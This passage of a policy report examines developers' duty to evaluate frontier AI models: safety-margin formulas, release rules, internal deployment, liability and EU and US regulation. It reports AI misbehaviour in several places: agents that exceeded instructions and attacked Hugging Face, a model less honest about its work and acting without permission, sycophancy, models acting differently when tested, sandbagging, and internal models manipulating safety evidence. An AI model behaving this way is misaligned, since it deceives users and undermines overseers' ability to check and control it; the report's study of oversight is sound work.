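Those scores come from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. They also measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they did. A company could score well while breaking its promises, and would score badly if it tested every week without promising to.

### Thresholds and safety margins

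A threshold is a result, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each threshold for risk with one for safeguards. For example, if a model can complete a certain share of realistic network attacks, its safeguards must withstand a certain amount of expert red-teaming. If the safeguards fall short, the developer should pause development or release until they are good enough.

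The threshold for action has to be lower than the level of ability that would be dangerous without new safeguards, because a model can improve between tests. Safeguards also take time to install, and the test may understate what the model can do. A simple formula combines these allowances:

Action level = C − g(d + r) − e

C is the level of concern, g is the fastest plausible improvement per month, d is the number of months between tests, and r is the number of months needed to respond. e is the allowance for error due to chance and weak elicitation.

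In this invented example, a developer becomes concerned if a model can complete 60% of a set of practice attacks. The model improves by four percentage points a month, and the test understates its ability by two points. The developer tests every three months and needs one month to install safeguards. It has mistakenly set the action level at 60%.

| Date | True ability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
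| 1 January | 52% | The test shows 50%, so the developer does nothing |
| 1 February | 56% | No test |
| 1 March | 60% | The model reaches the level of concern, but there is no test |
| 1 April | 64% | The test shows 62%, and work on safeguards begins |
| 1 May | 68% | The safeguards are ready |

The model spends two months above the level of concern without adequate safeguards, although the developer followed its own rule. If the developer allows four points for error, the formula gives a much lower action level:

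60 − 4 × (3 + 1) − 4 = 40%

The developer would then have acted on the January result of 50%, and the safeguards would have been ready on 1 February, when the model's true ability was 56%. A model that scored just under 40% in January would also stay below 60% until its safeguards were ready, if the developer's estimates were right.

Testing monthly would raise the action level to 48%. Keeping quarterly tests but having the safeguards ready in advance would raise it to 44%, and combining monthly tests with safeguards ready in advance would raise it to 52%. A developer that wants to use a capable model for longer without extra restrictions therefore has a reason to test more often and prepare early.

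The four-point allowance for error is modest. If a model scores near 50% on a test of about 420 independent tasks, chance alone could use up all four points at a one-sided 95% limit, leaving no allowance for weak elicitation having lowered the score. The developer also needs a margin for safeguards, because a red team that fails to break them in 100 hours might succeed in 150.

The hardest number to estimate is the fastest plausible improvement. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If tests showed that a model needed at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, testing again after a fourfold increase would leave a margin. But Anthropic found that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, so the company relied on observed trends and rough predictions.

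In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect the results. This was more honest about the evidence, but it made the rule easier to bend. Uncertainty about how wide a margin should be is a reason to widen it, at least where the possible harm is catastrophic. However, wide margins can delay useful models or burden them with unnecessary safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next tests.

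On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its framework. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company acted on this uncertain evidence. It required its strictest isolation for work on Astra and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until they met the new requirements.

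OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. If the company had waited for that result, it would have gone more than three weeks without the extra controls. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

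The attack on Hugging Face in July also prompted these changes, so the case does not show that the threshold would have been enough by itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring system had not covered the model responsible because OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities. A monitoring schedule based on a model's expected ability will fail when that expectation is too low. Some basic protections, such as isolation from the internet, should therefore apply before the first test.

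### Acting on expected progress

A developer can also base a threshold on what it expects to happen. Anthropic did this for AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to the automation of research.

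The doubling refers to progress in what AI can do, not to researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, which gives a ninefold increase overall. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The doubling must be measured against the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research.

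In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR, an outside evaluator, had published its own estimate of the acceleration five days earlier.

Acting on a forecast makes sense here for the same reason that a margin does. If AI is speeding up research, more progress happens between tests than it used to, and a developer that waits to observe a doubling may have little time to respond. But a forecast depends more on judgement than a test result does. A company could declare a threshold met early to look cautious, or delay the declaration by choosing a more modest forecast. Anthropic had also revised the definition in July, acknowledging that it had been hard to put into practice.

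If a model meets the threshold, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any Risk Report covering it whose public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop training when a model meets the threshold. But Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for cases where all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker.

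The first version of the policy was stricter. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, it could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace. This argument is serious, but every developer can make it. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could allow standards to fall across the industry.

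### Who decides, and when to write the rule

The people who run an evaluation should report what they found and how sure they are. Someone else should decide whether to proceed, because the decision also depends on benefits, safeguards and how much risk is acceptable. That person should have the authority to stop the launch and should not be the manager responsible for it.

At Anthropic, experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report. According to AINews, a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the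 company's leaders.

In both companies, leaders who also answer for commercial success have the main say in ordinary cases. Many other companies say less about who would challenge their leaders. Stelling and colleagues found that, across twelve companies, the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and that seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

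It should be easier to stop a model than to restart it. OpenAI's new monitoring system, for example, alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that the model is dangerous.

For planned decisions, as for regression tests, the developer should write the rule before seeing the results. The temptation to explain away a bad result is even stronger once the company has announced a launch date. A useful rule states:

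- the version of the model and the tests it must take
- the result that triggers action, and how to treat one that is too close to call
- what the developer will do, and who can approve an exception
- what happens if the results are late.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows what can happen when a release decision depends on weighing conflicting evidence at the last minute. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In May, the company said that its standard tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

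OpenAI released the update despite some testers' doubts because scores and user reactions were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had not specifically identified sycophancy. A better rule would have required the company to investigate an unexplained concern before release, for example by testing the behaviour that worried the testers. Letting any single doubt block a release would be too strict, because testers' doubts are often unfounded. OpenAI said afterwards that behavioural problems could block a release even when other results were good.

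Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its immediate predecessor in two areas of alignment testing. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. It sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

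*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. According to Zeff, the company chose to work on the safety of future models instead.

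The GPT-6.1 case suggests that evaluations can change a release decision, but it is weaker evidence that a written rule changed this one. It is unclear from Jain's phrase where the bar was or when OpenAI set it. The company was also under unusual pressure. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet the US president the next day. The same test results might not have stopped the release at a quieter time. Still, any developer can write a rule in advance that compares a new model with its predecessor, as long as the predecessor was safe enough.

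Fixing rules early is harder because the science changes quickly. Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or raise alarms at abilities that turned out to be harmless. Such problems justify updating a test, but not changing the consequences of a result after seeing it. A developer can settle the decision rule first and the final tests later, as with preregistration in stages. It should also record who approved any exception.

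Even changes made openly can undermine trust. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, but if the company can withdraw promises when they become inconvenient, outsiders have little idea what it will do under pressure.

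### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, while Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

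Keeping a model internal reduces some risks. Criminals cannot sign up to use it, and the developer can monitor a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers. The developer can also withdraw the model at once. However, the model may have more access inside the company than any customer would give it, and someone could still steal its weights. Anthropic's policy notes that AI systems used widely within a developer could manipulate the training of their successors, or the evidence staff use to judge whether those systems are safe.

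If a framework requires its most thorough tests before release, a model used only internally may never undergo them, even if it does much of the company's research. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring Risk Reports to cover internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But the company may publish its analysis after that research has begun, so the report cannot serve as permission to start.

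A developer can require separate tests before each expansion of a model's internal use. The first results might be good enough to let 20 researchers use the model in an isolated environment, but the developer would need more evidence before letting it change shared code, and more still before letting it help train its successor. The developer should also set a date for repeating the tests, because an internal model can gradually gain tools and permissions without any single change that seems important enough to trigger a review.

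## Why evaluation might be the developer's duty

Developers run most of the tests on their own models, but this may only be because they have the models. If testing is also their duty, other people are entitled to demand it, and a developer who neglects it does something wrong even if no harm follows.

The duty could be to run the tests, pay for them, act on the results, or prove that a model is safe enough before using or selling it. A developer could have one of these duties without the others. In many countries, for example, car owners have to pay for regular safety inspections but may not carry them out themselves. Likewise, even if developers should pay for evaluation, it doesn't follow that they should do it themselves.

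### The case for a duty

Developers know the most about their models because they control access to the training data, the early checkpoints and the version without safeguards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that nothing can replace a developer's own evaluations, because its researchers understand the model's design and have deeper access than an API gives. Testing the finished model is not enough, since it may reveal little about the original, especially after safety training. The paper concludes that leading developers have a "special responsibility" to support evaluations for extreme risks.

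Companies can also keep what they know about a danger from the public. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request in 2025, gives the example of the tobacco industry, where companies had evidence that their products were dangerous long before they admitted it. If only the developer can discover a danger, it arguably has a duty to look for it and to tell other people what it finds.

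However, developers choose to keep much of this knowledge to themselves, and they could let outsiders test the checkpoints. Their greater knowledge therefore supports a duty either to test the model properly or to give someone else the access to do so.

Control over the model is harder to share. A customer who finds a fault can only report it or stop using the product. The developer can find out why the fault arose, change the training method, or train a smaller model instead. Shevlane and colleagues say that sufficiently worrying results should delay a training run or pause one that has started. They advise developers to prepare by having other projects ready to use the idle computers and by not promising customers or investors a release date. A law could let a regulator block a model, but the regulator still couldn't repair it.

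Some tests also have to happen before anyone outside the company has access to the model. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that even a coding assistant used only by a developer's own staff might need testing before use, for example to see whether it could insert subtle weaknesses into code. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the agents were still being evaluated, so a duty that began at release would have come too late.

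A fault in a foundation model can pass into every product built on it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers offer their models to almost any industry, possibly including safety-critical ones. Suppose 500 companies build on the same model, and each would have to spend $20,000 to find a particular fault. Together they would spend $10 million and still have to ask the developer to fix it. If the developer can find the fault for $200,000, it makes sense for the developer to look. This reasoning does not cover faults that come from how one company uses the model, which the developer may not hear about until others have.

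The argument from profit is that whoever gains from a model should pay to find its faults. Without some duty, a developer may have too little reason to test. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost the developer $10 million and other people $100 million. On average, the test would save the developer only $500,000, which is less than it costs to run, but it would save the developer and others a combined $5.5 million.

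Those who profit from a model should generally pay for testing it, but profit is a poor way to decide which models need testing, because a university that gives a model away may earn nothing from it and still cause as much harm as a company would.

Anderljung and colleagues do not think developers will do enough voluntarily. They give three reasons for regulating the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, it is hard to prevent misuse of released models, and models can spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards. They call self-regulation an important first step but expect governments will have to help set and enforce standards.

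### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

In many industries, makers must show that a product is safe before they sell it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called cars, aircraft and drugs the best comparison for AI at its current stage. He wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model with unacceptable risks.

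The comparison holds in important ways. Patients and passengers cannot judge a product's safety for themselves, its maker knows most about it, and a failure can kill many people. The comparison also suggests that a conflict of interest need not disqualify a maker from testing its own product. Drug companies run and pay for many trials of their own drugs, and a regulator then decides whether the evidence is good enough.

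The comparison with drugs and aircraft is weaker on what the tests can establish. Regulators approve a drug for a stated condition and dose, and certify an aircraft to fly within stated limits. A foundation model has no comparable list of uses, so a regulator would first have to decide which dangers to test for. Using Amodei's four risks would make that decision manageable, but they leave out discrimination and bad medical advice, which may harm more people in an ordinary year.

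A model also differs from a drug in that it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues compare training a model to pass outside audits with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly during official tests and polluted far more on the road. The cars used software written for this purpose, but a model could learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

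Approval at the point of sale suits medicines because a drug in a warehouse harms nobody. It suits AI less well because a developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do, and because nobody can recall published weights the way a company can recall a faulty drug. According to Amodei, a drug also typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and most AI models would be long out of date by then.

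Amodei expects the comparison to fail eventually for another reason. The most powerful systems may become more like nuclear material than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules than the ones he proposed in June.

Aviation also shows the risk of relying on makers to evaluate their own products. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had misled the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the crashes.

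### Objections and replies

A developer that tests its own model has reasons to choose easy tests and to stop testing once the results are good. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

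This is a good argument against giving developers the final say, but not for excusing them from evaluating their models. An outsider who did all the testing would know less about the model and would still depend on the developer for access. Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers set up an evaluation team that is separate from the people who build the model and reports directly to the company's leaders, and that outside researchers and auditors also take part.

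These arrangements can correct a biased reading of the results, but a developer could still avoid running a test whose result it might not like. If the law punished developers only for dangers they knew about, they would have an incentive not to look for them. A duty to evaluate removes that incentive by holding developers responsible for dangers that a careful search would have found.

Developers also object, correctly, that they cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Users sometimes discover abilities the developer missed. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

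A duty of reasonable care would not have required OpenAI to foresee that, but it would require a developer today to try the technique, because it is now well known in the field. Developers have to keep searching after release, and what counts as a careful search changes as knowledge improves. Some dangers will still be easier for the deployer to foresee. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants should know more about employment discrimination than the developer of the underlying model.

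Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. A start-up or university may be unable to pay for a study with human volunteers or a team of professional hackers. But their models can still be dangerous, so they shouldn't be exempt from testing, just as small airlines aren't exempt from maintenance. A better solution is to match the amount of testing to the danger. A developer whose model is clearly weaker than ones already in wide use could run a few cheap tests of dangerous abilities, and do expensive studies only if the results were surprising. Governments and larger companies could also share tests and pay for some of the work.

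Developers who publish their weights may earn little from the model, yet their tests before publication matter more because they cannot withdraw it later. Publishing lets thousands of outsiders examine the model, and they may find faults that the developer could not afford to look for, but by then other people already have copies.

Another objection is that passing a test does not show that a model is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded in 2024 that evaluations alone cannot show that foundation models are safe. Shevlane and colleagues call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warn that developers who trust it too much could release dangerous models.

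This does little to weaken the case for a duty to look for faults, since a fault that a test finds is real even if the test missed others. It is a bigger problem for a duty to prove that a model is safe. If no set of tests can prove safety, a strict rule would either ban every model or lead everyone to pretend that a pass is proof. A more reasonable rule would require the developer to argue that the remaining risk is below a stated level. The argument would have to cover safeguards and monitoring as well as test results, and others would have to be able to challenge it.

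Critics also see safety testing as advertising. Customers and investors learn from a report on a model's dangerous abilities that the model is powerful, and a long list of tests makes the developer look careful. Shevlane and colleagues note that dangerous abilities often go together with general ability. They worry that a competitor that sees such results will think it is falling behind and spend less time on safety.

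Publicity can also do some good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new employees who joined because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. The evidence is his own account, which flatters his company. Even if the account is accurate, this pressure would encourage developers to run the kinds of tests that job applicants hear about, which may not be the kinds that find the most faults. Deciding before a test which results to publish would make it harder for developers to use the test only for promotion.

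### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. A large company can gain from a strict rule that hurts its smaller competitors more. The dispute over Amodei's proposals is partly about whether mandatory testing would do this.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, called for slower progress in AI and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. If testing is voluntary, a developer that spends two months on it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Several leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*,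 and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the main details:

- Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they start to develop a model or plan to use one internally.
- A federal agency or a licensed third party would audit them, and would use simulated cyberattacks to check whether someone could steal the weights.
- Independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's would work inside the companies.
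- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.
- The government could block training or release if a model's abilities passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

These proposals go further than Amodei's June proposals, which concentrated on release. They would apply before training and during internal use, when a developer's knowledge and control are greatest. Amodei says only a legal requirement can ensure every company complies. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, but Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards.

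David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models. He said the same requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now creating.

Simple arithmetic supports him. A $3 million assessment would cost 0.03% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 30% for one that earns $10 million. A company that makes 20 specialised models would be even worse off if each needed its own assessment.

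In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported Sacks saying that developers are responsible for safety, although he also thought that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He disagrees with Amodei about whether the state should enforce that duty, and against whom.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's October objection to a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic. The bill would classify models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier models. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", but he expected the bill to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually.

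A fixed limit would cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years and $2.5 million in eight. Legislators could raise the limit regularly, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that better data and training methods can produce a leading model with less computing, so a higher limit might exempt a dangerous one.

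Another way to protect small companies is to exempt those with less than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an article in Lawfare, some bills do this, but start-ups say they would still face extra work. One possible reason is that large customers might expect every supplier to meet the same standard, whatever the law requires. Exemptions also apply to some models that worry safety advocates. VandeHei and Allen report that these advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and customise, sometimes leaving few safeguards in place.

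Amodei says that Anthropic has supported regulation even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture, but his motives do not determine whether a proposal is right or whether it protects the company. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The proposals would burden different developers. Expensive assessments would hurt small developers most. The 60-to-90-day wait would probably hurt the leading companies more, because they have the strongest models to use in their research, but it might also help them stay ahead if their competitors had to wait just as long.

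Sacks has a strong argument against applying all five proposals to every custom model. His argument is much weaker against applying them only to the few companies that train the most capable models, as he came close to conceding in October. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number of such companies at roughly five.

### Dividing the work

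Some arguments for a duty to evaluate apply to parties other than the developer. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, give developers the main responsibility for evaluating their systems, but divide the work by what each party is best placed to study. Model developers should ensure that somebody has evaluated the model's capabilities for safety. Application developers should study how people interact with the application, including whether it works for different groups of users and whether it could harm others. Public bodies are better suited to studying effects on society, which may take years to appear.

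Weidinger and colleagues add that one organisation often develops both the model and the application. It then has both sets of duties, and good results for the model do not excuse it from testing the product. The following table extends their division to outside evaluators and to what each party should do with the results:

| Party | What it should test | What it should do with the results |
|---|---|---|
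| Developer | The model's abilities, tendencies and safeguards, from training onwards | Fix, delay or withhold the model, and tell deployers about known faults and untested uses |
| Deployer | The product, with its own users, data and tools | Restrict or withdraw the product, and report faults in the model to the developer |
| Outside evaluator | The developer's most important results, and dangers it may have missed | Report what it found and what it could not check |
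| State | Effects across many products, and dangers that require secret information to assess | Set minimum standards, and block or penalise where the law allows |

The division gives each task to a party with the knowledge and power to do it. It also prevents a developer from being the only judge of its own work when a mistake could be catastrophic. A developer that hires an outside evaluator should still keep its own duty, just as a company that hires an accountant must still keep honest records. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative framework, proposes that developers both test their own models and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

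How much the state can do depends on its powers and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would have little effect. The institute also questions the plan to create an industry of private assessors. It argues that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are so few developers to assess.

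When responsibility is divided, each party may assume another has done the work. Suppose a developer tests whether its model gives accurate information about medicines but not whether it notices that a user is confused. A hospital then builds a patient helpline on the model and tests only whether the software runs. Both organisations have test reports, but neither has tested the behaviour most likely to hurt a patient. A written list of what the developer tested and what it left to others would make the gap easier to see, though the hospital would still have to read the list and do the missing tests.

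### When a deployer changes an open-weight model

Responsibility is hardest to divide when the deployer changes the model. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and an online pharmacy fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on old customer chats and puts the new version on its website. A customer follows the model's advice to combine two medicines that are dangerous together and is badly hurt.

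The developer could say that the pharmacy changed the model and chose to use it for medical advice. The pharmacy could reply that it had added only a little training and relied on the developer's safety tests. Investigators can check part of these claims by asking the original and fine-tuned versions the customer's question many times, using the pharmacy's instructions and settings for both.

If the original model gave the dangerous advice in one of 100 attempts and the fine-tuned version gave it in 25, fine-tuning would account for about 24 of the 25 dangerous answers. If the original gave it in 20 attempts, fine-tuning would account for only about five of the 25. Published weights make this comparison easier because anyone can still run the original model, whereas a company may have withdrawn or changed a model kept on its own servers.

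The cause of the advice does not fully settle who was at fault. That also depends on what each party knew, what it told the other and what it should have tested:

| What investigators find | Who failed in their duty |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning caused the fault, and the pharmacy never tested the new version | The pharmacy |
| Fine-tuning caused the fault, and the developer knew this could easily happen but did not warn anyone | The developer, and the pharmacy if it did not test |
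| The original had the same fault, and the developer had recommended it for health advice | The developer, and the pharmacy if it did not test |
| The original had the same fault, but the developer had clearly stated that it was untested on medicines | Mainly the pharmacy |
| The advice was extremely rare in both versions, and both parties had tested carefully | Perhaps neither |

The last case shows the limits of a duty to evaluate. Careful testing can mean that nobody deserves blame when the customer is hurt, but the law may still reasonably make the pharmacy or the developer pay compensation. One reason is that both, unlike the customer, can insure against rare failures and include the cost in their prices.

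The developer's notice that the model was untested on medicines matters because the pharmacy could understand it and act on it. A general statement that users accept all risks would deserve less weight, because the pharmacy could not learn from it what to test.

Responsibility is divided differently if somebody deliberately fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals and then uses it to attack a power company's network. The attacker is most to blame. But the developer could have foreseen that someone would try this, so before publishing the model it should fine-tune it as an attacker might and test the result. Anderljung and colleagues' definition of a frontier model supports this, since it includes any foundation model that somebody could fine-tune to pose a severe risk to public safety.

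If a fine-tuned version of a model is much more dangerous than anything already available, the developer should not publish the weights, even if the original version passes every test. If equally capable models are already public, withholding another one would prevent much less harm. But if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases could add up to a large one.

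For less extreme risks, the developer can reduce the burden on deployers by publishing safety tests with the weights. The pharmacy could then run them on both versions as regression tests, with far less work than designing its own. It would need to add questions about medicines, because the developer cannot write tests for every business that might use the model. The pharmacy should also keep the results, so that investigators can see what it knew when it put the model on its website.

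## What laws and public commitments require

A law can require a developer to test its models to a set standard, or to publish its own testing plan and follow it. The European Union has broadly chosen the first approach, and California, New York and Illinois the second. The choice matters most when a developer's plan is weak, because under the second approach the developer can comply with the law just by following that plan.

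### The duty to test in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

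Article 55 of the Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, gives the developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other attacks. An explanatory note to the Act, on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, adds that evaluation is needed in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that testing can be internal or external.

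Article 55 is too short to guide an evaluator, so most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Developers may use it to show that they comply with Article 55 until a European technical standard replaces it. Those that don't sign must show compliance in another adequate way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. In May 2026, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed.

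The part of the Code that deals with evaluation is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They must test what the model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards withstand attack. Some testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody predicted.

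A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria. Those criteria must include measurable levels of risk and a safety margin to allow for testing errors and improvements in the model. The EU therefore sets a standard for the tests but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer must justify that decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

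The chapter's lead drafters expected it to apply to five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

### When the Code requires tests

The Code has two levels of testing. At the lighter level, signatories run evaluations such as automated benchmarks throughout the model's life. They choose the trigger points for these evaluations, such as dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development or increases in access, and justify them in their safety framework.

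A developer must complete a full assessment before release, and another whenever something seriously weakens the argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Examples include further post-training, new tools, a serious incident, or the discovery that the original tests poorly reflected real use. If the developer is making the change, it must finish the new assessment before giving customers the changed model.

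The table applies these rules to an invented model due for release on Thursday 1 October 2026. In this example, the developer has to advertise for an outside evaluator, and the dates are not adjusted for public holidays.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Open a public call for outside evaluators, for 20 business days |
| 3 September | Start the full evaluations, which usually need at least 20 business days |
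| 17 September | Approve the safety framework, two weeks before release |
| 1 October | Give the AI Office the full report on the model, or an interim one |
| 22 October | Deliver the full report, if the AI Office accepted a delay |
| 1 April 2027 | Update the report, if this is still one of the developer's most capable models |
| 1 October 2027 | Complete the yearly review of the framework |

This timetable leaves no time to choose between the evaluators who reply, or to fix a fault they find on the last day, so a careful developer would start weeks earlier. The framework may also be due sooner, because the developer must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. The developer can skip the April update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month.

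Because the Code ties the full assessment to release, a model that stays inside the company may get only the lighter tests, unless one of them gives a concerning result. The rule against proceeding with unacceptable risk still covers internal use.

### The Code's standard of evidence

Full evaluations have to meet the standard in Appendix 3 of the Code, which requires three properties.

| Property | Meaning | Evidence a developer could offer |
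|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the conditions of the test | Enough items, significance tests, repeated runs, transcript review, no test items in the training data |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | A varied test environment, and a record of how it differs from real use |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | A successful repetition by outsiders, or secure delivery of the data and code to the AI Office |

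These requirements cover much of what makes an evaluation sound, but the Code gives few numbers. For example, it calls for large enough samples but doesn't specify a size. Evaluators may find more detail in RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which gathers practices from machine learning, psychology, biology and other fields that may promote the same three properties.

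Appendix 3 sets more specific requirements for elicitation. Evaluators must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give the model tools like those it will have in real use. They must also reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. The evaluation team should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the score.

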